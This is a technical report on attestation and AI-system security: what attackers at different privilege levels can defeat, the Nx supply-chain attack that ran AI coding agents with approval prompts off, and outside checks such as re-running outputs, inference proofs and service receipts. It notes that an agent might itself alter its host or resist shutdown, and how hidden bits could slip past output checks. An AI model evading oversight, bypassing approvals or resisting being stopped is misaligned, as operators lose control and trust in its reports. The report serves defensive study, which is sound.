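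Another approach is to make the private key harder to steal. Kolga and Albers (2026), in *Why Your RA-TLS Private Key Is the Weakest Link*, favour keeping it in an SVSM, a small module that runs inside a confidential virtual machine at a higher privilege level than the operating system. An intruder in the operating system then couldn't copy the key. But if the intruder could still get signatures from the module, B could send it handshakes to sign, and the module would be another signing oracle. Kolga works for Google Cloud and Albers for Fr0ntierX, so both have a commercial interest in confidential computing.

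To guard against stolen keys, Chuang and colleagues recommend accepting reports only from registered machines. This doesn't stop a relay, because the relayed report does come from a registered machine. Users also need a trustworthy way to obtain the list of registered machines. Participants in the SEAT discussions have asked how a user's software would learn which processor identities are legitimate. If the operator supplies the list, the user is relying on the operator again.

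*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes checking which organisation a machine belongs to, on the assumption that nobody can physically attack machines in a trustworthy organisation's care. It argues that this also limits relay, because an attacker could not extract the private key. The assumption rules out stealing the key with equipment attached to the server, but a software bug could still leak it. The approach also doesn't suit a service meant to protect users from the organisation that owns the machines.

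A distance check relies on the speed of light. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a machine that answers within one millisecond can be at most 100 kilometres away. But a TPM's signing time varies. If signing usually takes 200 milliseconds but the verifier has to allow 205, an attacker can use the spare five milliseconds to reach a machine 500 kilometres away. A relay to a rack ten metres away adds only about 0.1 microseconds, too little to detect over the internet. Parno's laptop owner is better placed, because someone at the machine can connect a cable directly to it or compare its key with one printed on the case.

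Public logs usually list software. The blog Unmitigated Risk describes how Apple publishes every production build of its Private Cloud Compute service in a log, and how Apple devices connect only to machines whose measurements match an entry. This makes it hard for Apple to run a secret version for one user. But a match doesn't show which machine receives the data, because a report relayed from a genuine machine also matches. A log of machines, such as the processor certificates Meta publishes through Cloudflare, could reveal an unexpected addition, but not an attacker's use of a key stolen from a machine already listed.

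## Which safety properties are lost when the endpoint is compromised?

An attacker who controls the operating system can defeat every safety property that the machine enforces by itself, and an attacker with ordinary user rights can defeat many of them. An attacker who controls only the host beneath a confidential virtual machine can defeat far fewer, as long as the hardware isolation holds, but can always switch the service off.

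Suppose a company's server runs an AI agent that answers customers and issues refunds. The company relies on the server to run the intended model with its system prompt intact, and to pass each answer through a filter that blocks forbidden content. Customers' messages and the model's weights must stay secret. The company also needs accurate logs, genuine human approval for large refunds, limits on the agent's tools and credentials, and a way to stop the agent.

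### Three levels of access

Here, an attacker with ordinary user rights can run programs under the same account as the AI system but isn't an administrator. An attacker can gain this access by exploiting a bug in the inference program or by hiding malware in a package that a developer installs. The attacker can read and change whatever that account can. An attacker using a different account on a well-configured server could reach much less.

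An attacker who controls the operating system controls its kernel. Every other program depends on the kernel to open files, send data and check what else is running, so the attacker can give all of them false information.

An attacker who controls the host, such as a dishonest cloud administrator, controls the hypervisor but not the operating system inside the confidential virtual machine. RAND describes trusted execution environments as protecting data and code even under a compromised operating system, which is true of the host's operating system. If an attacker takes over the kernel inside the virtual machine, the isolation still keeps the host out but does not protect against the attacker, who is already inside.

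At any of these levels, the party altering the host may be the AI agent itself.

The table shows what each attacker can defeat. Its last column assumes that the hardware works as promised and protects the accelerator as well as the main processor. It also assumes that measured code checks the model, filter and prompt, and that the machine receives secrets only after a verifier accepts its report.

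| Property | Ordinary user rights | Operating-system control | Control of the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended model and weights | Yes, if the account can change the file or choose another | Yes | No |
| Working output filters | Often, by going around them | Yes | No |
| Intact system prompt | Yes, if the account can edit or override it | Yes | No |
| Secrecy of inputs | Yes, for data the account handles | Yes | No, apart from side channels |
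| Secrecy of weights | Yes, if the account can read the file | Yes | No, apart from side channels |
| Truthful logs | Yes, for new entries | Yes | Partly, by deleting or withholding entries |
| Genuine human approval | Yes, if the agent's own software asks for it | Yes, unless another machine checks it | No, but the host can block it |
| Limits on tools and credentials | Yes, for limits set in the agent's own software | Yes, for every limit on that machine | No, but the host can cut off the tools |
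| Ability to stop the system | Partly | Yes, until someone cuts the power or network | Yes, until the system needs something from outside |

The entries in the last column are valid only if the assumptions hold. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* warns that a privileged host may be able to read or change decrypted weights, credentials and data if the protection doesn't extend to the accelerator. Trail of Bits draws a similar lesson from WhatsApp's Private Processing, where an attacker may be able to exploit any input that isn't measured.

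### What an ordinary account can do

The weights file shows why secrecy is harder to protect than integrity. An operator can make the file read-only, so a compromised inference program can't alter it. But the program has to read the weights to use them, and an attacker running under the same account can read them too.

Read-only weights don't guarantee that the right model runs. Inference programs usually take the model's location from a setting, and an attacker who can edit that setting can point the program at a different file. If the system prompt is stored in a settings file, an attacker who can edit that file can change the prompt too.

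An attacker can often get around an output filter without changing it. Suppose the filter is a separate program that passes each customer's question to the model and checks the answer before sending it back, and the model accepts requests from any program on the server. A malicious program can then query the model directly and get unfiltered answers, while customers still get filtered ones. To change what customers receive, the attacker has to alter the filter or its settings, but not the model's weights. Rogers makes the general point that a compromised host can corrupt a model's outputs or guardrails while the model appears to work normally.

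Whether limits on an agent's tools survive a compromise depends on which program enforces them. Many agents require a person's approval before running a command, but the agent itself enforces this requirement, so an attacker under the same account can start another copy with it switched off. Restrictions that the kernel enforces, such as file permissions, still hold against this attacker.

Microsoft recommends putting a mediator, an ordinary program with fixed rules, between the model and its tools. The mediator permits only listed actions, restricts their details and frequency, and releases credentials only for actions it has approved. Suppose it allows 20 refunds a day of up to £50 each. If the mediator runs under a separate account, an attacker with ordinary rights over the agent can steal at most £1,000 a day. An attacker who controls the kernel can change the rules, unless the mediator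 runs on another machine. Microsoft acknowledges that a permitted action isn't necessarily safe, and wants independent approval for actions that are irreversible or have serious consequences.

An attacker with ordinary rights also has some power to resist being stopped. A program can ignore a request to exit, but an administrator can have the kernel end it by force. The attacker might have scheduled another copy to start a minute later, so the administrator has to find the scheduled job as well. An attacker who controls the kernel can list the program as stopped while it continues to run.

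Logs are also least reliable when the kernel is compromised. Security tools on a server rely on the kernel for information about suspicious programs, file changes and network connections. Rogers, whose company sells a kernel monitor, notes that some rootkits edit the kernel's records directly, so even tools that work correctly are given false information. Signing the logs doesn't help, because the attacker can get the machine to sign false entries.

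### What a host can do without reading memory

NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which containers run inside confidential virtual machines and a key service releases the model's decryption key only after attestation. It claims that this design protects the weights, prompts and software from the host's administrator. The design doesn't protect, among other things, availability, network connections between applications, or storage outside the virtual machine. The host can end a workload at any time or refuse to start it.

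Control over storage lets the host damage logs that it can't read. Suppose the virtual machine writes an encrypted log to a disk that the host provides:

1. The host copies the disk when the log has 300 entries.
2. The agent adds 200 more entries, including some that the host's administrator wants to hide.
3. The host restarts the virtual machine and gives it the old copy of the disk.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the log successfully and finds 300 genuine entries.

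The encryption and signatures on the remaining entries are still valid because the host hasn't changed any of them. The virtual machine needs an outside record, such as a count kept on another machine, to detect that 200 entries are missing.

A compromised host can also keep an AI system running after the system's owner wants it stopped. If the owner rents the host, the shutdown request goes to the host's management software, which can report success and do nothing. The owner could send a signed stop command to the software inside the virtual machine, but the host can discard it along with the rest of the network traffic.

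The company still has some control over what the agent can do. Microsoft suggests treating access to secrets as a renewable lease, which ends if the machine stops providing acceptable evidence. If the agent's credentials last ten minutes and the company stops renewing them, the agent can use outside services for at most another ten minutes. A model already in memory can continue to generate text, but the host can't restart it from encrypted files once the key service refuses to release the key. Devices that work offline are harder to stop because, as Microsoft points out, they can't rely on live revocation and have to enforce such rules themselves.

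Keeping data secret from the host doesn't guarantee that it stays secret from everyone at the provider. NVIDIA notes that customers may distrust the model's owner as well as the hardware's owner. Memory encryption doesn't stop the software inside the virtual machine from sending prompts to its developer, so the customer also has to know what that software does.

It can be hard to tell where a prompt leaked. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that the campaign revealed a breach or misuse, and that OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, the maker of the dstack toolkit, which runs models only inside trusted execution environments. Miller notes that providers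 using such environments together handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens (pieces of text) that OpenRouter processes each day, so they are overrepresented in this small sample. This is weak evidence about the hardware, because the use of a fake secret shows that the prompt leaked but not whether it leaked from inside the protected machine.

### A sound server and a compromised phone

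Attestation of a server provides no evidence about the user's device. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties organisation, lists three properties a networked AI service needs before anyone should trust it with confidential messages: nobody can copy the data off the server, the server runs the software the user expects, and the user's device can verify this remotely. A service could have all three while malware on the user's phone reads every message.

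Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) make the same distinction in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*. End-to-end encryption keeps the messaging company from reading messages, but it guarantees nothing about a message once it reaches a phone. Portnoy and Klosowski are less concerned about AI features that run entirely on the device than about those that send text to a company's server. That makes sense if the threat is the company, but moving the model to the phone doesn't help against malware there, because the messages and the model are then both on the compromised machine.

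Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the Private Processing server encrypts its results with a key that only the server and the user's device hold. The phone must decrypt them for the user to read, so an attacker who controls the phone's operating system can read the text on the screen or take the key from memory. The attacker can also interfere with attestation, because the phone is the verifier. Altered software could skip the check, connect to any server, and show the user the usual screen.

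Approvals have a similar weakness. Suppose the agent asks a manager to approve a payment:

1. The attested server sends the manager's phone a request to approve £4,000 to an unfamiliar account.
2. Malware on the phone changes the display to £40 to a regular supplier.
3. The manager taps "approve".
4. The phone signs an approval of the original request and returns it.
5. The server finds a valid signature from the right phone and makes the payment.

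Malware with enough control could also tap the button itself. Either way, the server receives the same message as after a genuine approval. Requiring a fingerprint would stop malware from approving payments while the manager is asleep, but not from deceiving the manager about what the fingerprint approves. Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen can be deceived in a similar way. Microsoft therefore advises against treating anything on a screen as authorisation.

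A compromised phone usually harms only its user and the people they talk to, and it doesn't alter the model for anyone else. A compromised server can affect everyone who uses it, so an attacker might put much more effort into compromising one.

### Reading messages without malware

A device can expose messages even if nobody has broken into it. In *AI agents pose new challenge to encrypted messaging privacy*, Shivam reports on a Reuters investigation into Muse, an AI agent from Meta. A Meta employee had complained that Muse reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, although she had not given Muse access to other apps. Reuters then ran tests with Signal and the AI Now Institute, a research organisation.

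On Android, Muse could read message text from notifications. On a Mac, it could open Signal, take screenshots and extract the text, using permissions granted during setup. The tests did not reproduce this on an iPhone. Meta replied that Muse uses only permissions that users explicitly grant, and that the agent had invented some of the incidents employees reported. Invention may explain some of those reports, but it doesn't explain the test results.

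Measuring the phone's software would not have revealed a problem, because the operating system, Signal and Muse were all genuine and the user had granted the permissions. A verifier would need to check which permissions each program holds and apply a rule that no AI agent may read another app's messages.

Signal has since added its own restrictions. *Signal Takes a Radical Step to Block Gemini and Siri*, from It's FOSS, reports that the Android app turns on screenshot blocking when it first detects an AI assistant reading its screen, while recent iPhones block screenshots inside the app by default. Signal calls the protection incomplete. It doesn't work on every Android phone, users can switch it off, and Macs don't have it.

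Each person in a conversation also depends on everyone else's device. Suppose every phone in a ten-person group independently has a 2% chance of exposing the messages. The chance that at least one does is:

```
1 − 0.98^10 = 1 − 0.817 = 0.183
```

An attacker can even add a device to a user's account. *Using Device Linking to Eavesdrop on WhatsApp and Signal* (Schneier, 2026) describes how Germany's Customs Office connected police-controlled computers to suspects' accounts. WhatsApp and Signal let users link a computer to their phone, and the service delivers messages to both. The police needed brief access to the phone or an intercepted verification code, but didn't have to break the encryption. Every machine involved could pass attestation, because the fault is in the list of machines that receive the messages.

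### The attack on the Nx packages

Attackers have already used AI agents installed on developers' machines. On the evening of 26 August 2025, they published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software that developers download about 4 million times a week. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, describes it as the first known case of malware turning developers' AI assistants into tools for an attack. It worked as follows:

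1. When a developer installed the package, npm automatically ran a script inside it.
2. The script collected credentials for GitHub and npm, private keys and environment variables.
3. It looked for three AI agents that run from the command line: Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q.
4. It started any it found with approval prompts switched off, and told them to search the machine for files that might contain cryptocurrency wallets or keys.
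5. It used the stolen GitHub credential to publish the results in a new public repository.

The attackers needed only ordinary user rights for this, and their instructions told the AI agents not to use administrator rights. They didn't have to defeat the approval prompts either. JFrog's *Nx Supply Chain Attack Targets AI Tool Users* (2025) notes that the script bypassed the agents' protections with an option designed for that purpose. Developers use such options to let an agent work unattended, and the agent has no way to check whether the developer or a malicious script set them.

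Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* describes the technique as a form of "living off the land", an older practice in which attackers use trusted programs already on the machine. The AI agents probably weren't essential, since an ordinary search program could have found most of the same files. The script stole the GitHub and npm credentials without using them. But the case shows that an agent's own safeguards offer little protection once malware can decide how to start the agent.

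npm began removing the packages a little over four hours after the first one appeared. At the average rate, developers would have downloaded Nx about 100,000 times in that period, though many of those downloads would have been of older, clean versions. Some victims hadn't knowingly installed Nx at all. An Nx extension for a popular code editor fetched the latest version just to check its number, and that was enough to run the script.

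The malware could also steal users' keys for the agents. Kurmi advises victims to replace their keys for Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, along with all their other credentials, because such keys are often stored in the files and variables that the script collected. Someone with a copied key can run the model from anywhere at the victim's expense.

Kurmi compares the Nx attack with two others on coding assistants. In one, attackers put a backdoor in the rules files that guide an assistant's work. In the other, someone manipulated Amazon Q extensions with destructive system prompts. Hashing the rules and prompts could expose such changes if someone had recorded the approved versions. Hashing would not have exposed the Nx attack, because the attackers sent a new request to an unaltered agent.

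### What attestation would have shown

Most forms of attestation would have found nothing wrong with a laptop infected through Nx:

| Evidence | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Build provenance for the package | Missing from the malicious version |
| Boot measurements of the laptop | Normal, because the script changed no firmware, boot loader or kernel |
| A check of the running kernel | Normal |
| A hash of the AI agent's program | Normal, because the program was genuine |
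| Attestation of the server running the model | Normal, because the request came from the developer's account |
| A record of how the agent started | Approval prompts switched off |

Build provenance would have been the most useful. The attackers used a stolen credential to publish the malicious version directly to npm, and Kurmi points out that it lacked provenance. An installer that required provenance would have rejected it. That requirement would not have stopped the later attack on TanStack, whose malicious packages had valid provenance from the real build system.

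IMA, the Linux module that hashes files, might have recorded the script if its policy covered scripts as well as programs. But developers constantly install and write new code, so their laptops produce many hashes that are new to any verifier. Rejecting these hashes would make the laptop useless for development, but accepting them would let the malicious script through. This kind of check works much better on a production server that runs a fixed set of files.

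Monitoring behaviour works better here than checking hashes. Kurmi ran one of the malicious versions under StepSecurity's Harden-Runner, which watches automated builds, and it flagged the unexpected connections to GitHub. He was writing for StepSecurity, which sells the product, and the package was already known to be malicious. But the result is plausible, because installing a build tool is a narrow task that shouldn't involve creating repositories. The same activity would stand out less on a developer's laptop, where connections to GitHub are routine.

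### What comes back after detection

About 41 hours after npm removed the packages used in the Nx attack, researchers reported a second wave, in which attackers used the stolen credentials to make companies' private repositories public. They also copied repositories into other compromised accounts, so some data could remain available after its owner had secured the original. GitHub had already hidden the first repositories of stolen secrets, but anyone who had downloaded them still had the contents.

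Detection therefore restores some properties but not others:

| Property | What can return | What stays lost or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Model, filters and system prompt | All three, after a clean rebuild | Answers that users have already acted on |
| Secrecy of inputs | Secrecy of new prompts | Every prompt the attacker copied |
| Secrecy of weights | Protection for future models | Any weights the attacker copied |
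| Truthful logs | Reliable entries after the rebuild | Entries from the period of compromise |
| Human approval | Genuine approval of new actions | Irreversible actions taken on false approvals |
| Limits on credentials | Limits on newly issued credentials | Data and money already taken |
| Ability to stop the system | Control of the rebuilt system | Control of a copied model running elsewhere |

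A rebuild is clean only if the operator starts from files that the attacker never touched. If an attacker broke in on 3 March and the operator noticed on 20 March, restoring the backup from 10 March would bring back the attacker's changes. If nobody knows when the break-in happened, the operator has to rebuild from original sources and compare the hashes with reference values from outside the machine. Microsoft's design helps with this because it treats every local change as a departure from the approved state. Kurmi advises Nx victims to remove the package and its effects, and consider reinstalling the entire system.

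If the operator replaces a password while malware is still on the machine, the attacker can copy the new one. The operator should therefore revoke the old credentials immediately, then issue new ones from a clean machine.

The share of a secret that an attacker can copy before detection depends on the secret's size. A 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, so if the operator cuts the connection after one minute, the attacker has about 5% of it. One minute is far more than enough to copy every password on the server and a large number of conversations.

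An attacker who copies the whole model can run it without the filter, the system prompt or the logs, and the company cannot switch that copy off.

If a host denies service, the company's only remedy is to start the system on another provider's machines. Its key service can release the model's key to the new machines once they pass attestation. The company needs copies of the model and data that the first host doesn't control, and the new host will have the same power to switch the system off.

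## Which checks do not rely on the endpoint's own report?

An operator can re-run sampled outputs on a trusted machine, require cryptographic proofs of the model's calculations, collect records signed by the services an agent calls, or keep network and credential logs on other machines. These four methods examine what the checked machine produced or did. Measurement from a hypervisor also works from outside the checked system, but it examines the machine's memory.

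| Check | What it can catch | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running sampled outputs | A replaced model, altered weights or altered answers, if they affect the sample | Copied data, and anything outside the sample | A second, trusted machine that can run the model |
| Proofs of inference | A wrong calculation behind an answer that needs a proof | Copied data, and harmful answers from the right model | Far more computation than the answer itself |
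| Receipts from services | Actions that the agent's own log omits or misdescribes | Calls to services that issue no receipts | Every service has to take part |
| Network and credential logs | Unexpected destinations, large transfers, and stolen credentials in use elsewhere | Small leaks through permitted connections | Storage, and staff to investigate alarms |

A proof of inference usually comes from the endpoint, but a compromised endpoint can't construct a valid proof of a false result, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the machine that sent the proof.

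### Re-running a sample of outputs

Suppose an auditor keeps a clean copy of a company's model on a machine the attacker can't reach. The auditor runs this copy on some of the prompts that the company's server has answered and compares its answers with the server's.

Suppose also that an attacker alters 1% of 10,000 outputs, which is 100 outputs, and the auditor re-runs 1% of all outputs at random. Each altered output has a 99% chance of escaping the sample, so the chance of catching at least one is:

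```
1 − 0.99^100 = 1 − 0.366 = 0.634
```

The figure of 63% assumes that every alteration is visible on re-running. If only half are visible, it falls to 39%. It also depends heavily on how many outputs the attacker alters:

| Altered outputs | 1% re-run | 5% re-run |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |

Sampling works well against an attacker who changes answers for many users, but poorly against one who waits for a particular customer and changes a single answer.

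The attacker must not know in advance which outputs the auditor will choose. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes this arrangement for a model trained partly on computers that its developers didn't trust. The developers rewarded the computers' owners for valid work and penalized them for invalid work, and the owners didn't know which batches would be checked. Such a penalty may deter a paid contractor, but it doesn't deter an intruder on somebody else's server.

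The auditor also needs to get the prompts and answers from the users' software, or from a gateway in front of the server. If the compromised server supplies them, it can send the auditor a correct answer after sending the user a different one.

### Why an honest re-run may not match

Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant digits:

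```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  →  100 + 0.4  →  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  →  100 + 0.8  →  101
```

A language model adds millions of numbers, and different GPUs and software add them in different orders, which can slightly change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt through a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, even though the software always picked the most likely token. An auditor who required identical text could therefore wrongly accuse an honest server.

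Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, allow for rounding by comparing activations, the intermediate numbers that a model produces as it processes text:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the server takes the 128 largest activations from the model's last layer.
2. It packs their positions and values into a fingerprint of 258 bytes.
3. The auditor passes the whole prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model.
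4. The auditor compares the new activations with the fingerprint, and rejects the answer if they differ by more than a set tolerance.

Rounding seldom changes a large number's exponent, the part that sets its rough size. TOPLOC's main test therefore counts mismatched exponents and allows up to 38 out of 128. Unaltered runs on different GPUs and with different software produced at most 28 mismatches. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125.

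TOPLOC made no mistakes in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues set its tolerances using error measurements from the same experiments, so new hardware would be a harder test. They also acknowledge that slight retraining and small prompt changes are much harder to detect.

TOPLOC has a more serious weakness against an attacker who wants to change answers. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest server can write any text, run the correct model over it, and produce a perfect fingerprint. The fingerprint shows that the correct model processed the text, but not that the model generated it.

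### Checking the choice of each token

DiFR also checks the choice of tokens. A model scores every possible next token. In a common sampling method, the software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. A starting number, called a seed, determines all of the noise. If the server and auditor use the same seed, they should nearly always pick the same token.

Suppose the auditor's copy gives these totals for the next word in a description of an investment:

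```
word      model's score   shared noise   total
"safe"    4.00            0.20           4.20
"risky"   3.60            0.65           4.25
"fine"    1.00            0.50           1.50
```

The auditor expects "risky". If the server picked "fine", the gap is 2.75, which is far too large for rounding to explain. If it picked "safe", the gap is only 0.05, and an honest server with slightly different rounding might also have picked it. The auditor therefore averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold set from runs known to be honest.

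In tests on three models, over 98% of tokens from honest servers matched exactly. Within 300 tokens, DiFR almost perfectly distinguished models whose weights had been compressed to 4 bits. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a subtler change, reduced precision in the intermediate results the model keeps while writing. A version of DiFR that also compares activations could detect the 4-bit weights from two tokens.

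Rare changes were harder to detect. On the largest model, Karvonen and colleagues simulated a fault that chose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. When they pooled honest results from different types of GPU, the average gap didn't reliably reveal this fault. Scores that gave more weight to rare, large gaps worked better. An attacker who rewrites a whole sentence would usually create several large gaps, but one who only swaps "risky" for "safe" when the two are almost equally likely might go undetected.

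The auditor needs the weights and the seed, so ordinary users can't apply DiFR to a model whose developer keeps the weights private. The user or auditor should also choose the seed, because attackers could otherwise try many seeds until one gave an answer useful to them. Users of open models don't need a seed if they request answers without random noise, but a malicious server could recognise such requests and answer only those honestly.

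Checking a finished answer takes less computation than writing it because the model can process all its tokens at once. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking is often three to five times as efficient, so re-running 1% of outputs would add only about 0.2% to 0.3% to the total computation. The trusted machine may cost much more than this extra computation, and private prompts copied to it could leak from there too.

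### Exact matching

An auditor who could predict the rounding errors wouldn't need a tolerance. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software versions, number format, division of work among GPUs, and batch size were all the same. The exceptions came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order the GPU finishes computing them.

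Only the batch size changes constantly during normal service, and a server can record it as one extra number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduces the results of four types of NVIDIA GPU on an ordinary processor. Most tests of the software covered individual parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, so they don't show that the software is practical for auditing a large service.

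Other projects make servers calculate in a fixed way. *EigenAI* (2026) does this so that auditors only need to test whether two outputs are equal. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) contrasts Verde, which fixes the order of additions across different hardware, with TAO, which sets a permitted error for each operation. Cankaya cites an earlier attempt to make results independent of batch size, which reduced a server's throughput by about 20%.

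Exact matching matters because an attacker can hide information in the differences a check tolerates. Suppose 2% of tokens could legitimately take either of two values, and an attacker uses each such choice to encode one bit. A 256-bit key would then fit in about 12,800 tokens of normal-looking text. Exact matching would expose those choices, but it would not detect an attacker who copied the key out through another connection.

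### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference lets a user check a model's calculation without repeating it. Most of that calculation is multiplication of large tables of numbers, called matrices, and a classic shortcut shows how a check can be cheaper than the original work. Suppose a server claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = 1 2    B = 5 6    C = 19 22
    3 4        7 8        43 50
```

The checker picks random numbers, say 1 and 2, and uses them to combine the columns:

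```
B applied to (1, 2)    = (17, 23)
A applied to (17, 23)  = (63, 143)
C applied to (1, 2)    = (63, 143)
```

The last two lines agree. If the server had changed the 50 to 51, the last line would have been (63, 145). For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications, and this check takes about 50 million. The server must commit to C before it has the random numbers, because otherwise it could construct a wrong C that passes.

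Proof systems use related methods to cover the rest of the model, and the checker doesn't need the full matrices. Many are also zero-knowledge, meaning the proof reveals nothing about the weights beyond the truth of the claim. The user checks the proof against a published commitment to the approved model. The commitment works somewhat like a hash.

Estimates of proving time vary enormously. Ong and colleagues calculated that zkLLM, a 2024 system, would need about 23 days to generate proofs for a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model. They multiplied the time for one proof by the number of tokens, but one proof can apparently cover a whole text. *Sable* (2026) puts zkLLM's proving time at 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, which gives about 13 minutes for the same answer. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found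 that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an inference by a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to verify it.

Newer systems are much faster. At the speeds in *Sable*, a proof for a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 15 to 24 seconds per 1,000 tokens, though *Sable* used a more powerful GPU than zkLLM, and *Sable*'s proofs don't hide the weights. Proofs are still slow on ordinary processors. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) needed 526 seconds for 16 tokens from GPT-2 Large, a small model by current standards. At these speeds, an operator could prove a few important answers but not every reply from a busy service.

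To reduce the computation needed for proofs, the server in *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) commits to its calculations and then proves only a random selection of them. By default, a server could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. The design suits a customer who suspects the provider of saving money with a cheaper model, and Song explicitly excludes small changes to answers from its scope. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% would still not protect a user against a single altered sentence, and it would raise the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiply the computation needed for proofs by about 6.6.

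An auditor can also ask for proofs of only some answers. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the auditor sends requests that look like any other user's and demands proofs after receiving the replies. The auditor combines results from many requests, so the method finds persistent changes rather than isolated ones.

Even a full proof shows only that somebody has a correct calculation leading from the prompt to the answer. It doesn't show which machine performed the calculation or whether anyone copied the prompt. If the approved model has a backdoor or follows a malicious instruction in a web page, the proof will still be valid for the harmful answer.

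### Receipts from the services an agent calls

The receiving service can keep a record of an agent's actions that a compromised agent can't rewrite. *Notarized Agents*, a proposal dated 30 May 2026, sets out a protocol called Sello for doing this:

1. The agent's owner includes an encryption key in the signed token that authorises the agent.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service, such as a payment company.
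3. The service carries out or refuses the request, and writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, then signs it with the service's own key.
5. It adds the receipt to a public log.
6. The owner searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures, and decrypts them.

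The owner can then compare the receipts with the agent's own log to find missing entries, as the mail gateway's records revealed the unlogged email in Zhao's example. This works even if the attacker controls the agent's entire server, because the attacker can't forge or alter a service's receipts without that service's key.

Receipts take little computing time. On a laptop, the median time was 0.45 milliseconds to create a receipt and 0.28 milliseconds to check one. Each receipt was 467 bytes. These measurements used a simulated log and exclude network delays.

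The owner gets no receipt if the agent changes files on its own server or calls a service that doesn't take part. *Notarized Agents* acknowledges that no service had adopted the protocol in 2026 and that services have little reason to. For now, a company can get part of the benefit by comparing the agent's log with the records its bank or email provider already supplies.

A log's operator can also withhold receipts. If 20 receipts match a token, the operator could return only ten, and all ten would pass every check. The owner can reduce this risk by requiring services to use several logs, or by downloading a whole log and searching it. A service that colludes with the attacker can sign false receipts. Other services involved in the same action might have records that contradict them, but the owner can't detect the collusion from a single receipt.

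### Checking the outcome as well as the request

A receipt shows that a request arrived, but the request may not have had the effect the owner intended. In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied AI agents that change network routers' settings. They replayed 45 sets of commands, 32 of which achieved the intended result. A checker that saw only the commands and the routers' immediate replies could not confirm any of the successes. Their system, EvidenceNet, queried the routers after the changes and judged all 45 correctly.

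The source and timing of the evidence also matter. In another test, Zhang and colleagues supplied 27 sets of observations that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, replaced another record, or dated from before a fault. A checker that read only the contents accepted all 27, but EvidenceNet rejected them all because it tracks the source of each observation and discards old observations after every change. EvidenceNet assumes that the routers are sound, so an attacker who controlled one could still supply false readings.

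*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies a similar idea to messages between agents. A separate signing service records the agent's tool calls, and the receiving agent treats a claim as proven only if a party other than the sender recorded the evidence. In a benchmark with 712 false messages, PCM accepted ten, while a common protocol without such evidence accepted all 712. All ten cited something that had been true earlier, such as a software test that passed before the code changed. Ghosh designed both PCM and the benchmark, so attackers may find lies that the benchmark doesn't include.

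The operator must run the signing service where the attacker can't control it, preferably on another machine. PCM can't prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to show.

### Network and credential logs

A network log kept by a router or proxy shows which addresses a server contacted, when, and how much data it sent. Ghosh includes such proxies among the outside observers in PCM. The log is useful only if the server has no other route to the internet and its administrators can't edit the log with the passwords they use for the server.

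Large data thefts are easier to detect than small ones. Suppose a server normally sends 50 gigabytes a day, and the operator sets an alarm for 10% above that. An attacker who stays just under the limit can send about 5 extra gigabytes a day, so copying a 140-gigabyte model would take about 28 days. That gives the operator time to find the attacker in other ways. A stolen password, by contrast, fits in a single ordinary-looking message, and encryption usually prevents a network proxy from reading it.

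A credential log records which credentials an organisation issued and where they were used. If a server's credential appears at an unfamiliar address, or while the server is switched off, someone has probably copied it. But if the attacker uses the credential from the compromised server, the log looks normal. The operator would then have to notice unusual requests, such as a customer-service agent asking for payroll records.

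### What a pass, a failure or silence means

An outside check can fail on a sound machine or pass on a compromised one. To interpret a result, the operator also needs an estimate of how common compromise is. Suppose 1 machine in 1,000 is compromised, and a check detects 90% of compromised machines but gives false alarms on 2% of sound ones. For 100,000 machines, the expected results are:

| | Check fails | Check passes | Total |
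|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

A machine that fails therefore has a 4% chance of being compromised, since only 90 of the 2,088 failing machines are. That is 43 times the original risk, but most failures are still false alarms. A pass lowers the risk to about 0.01%, or 10 in 97,912.

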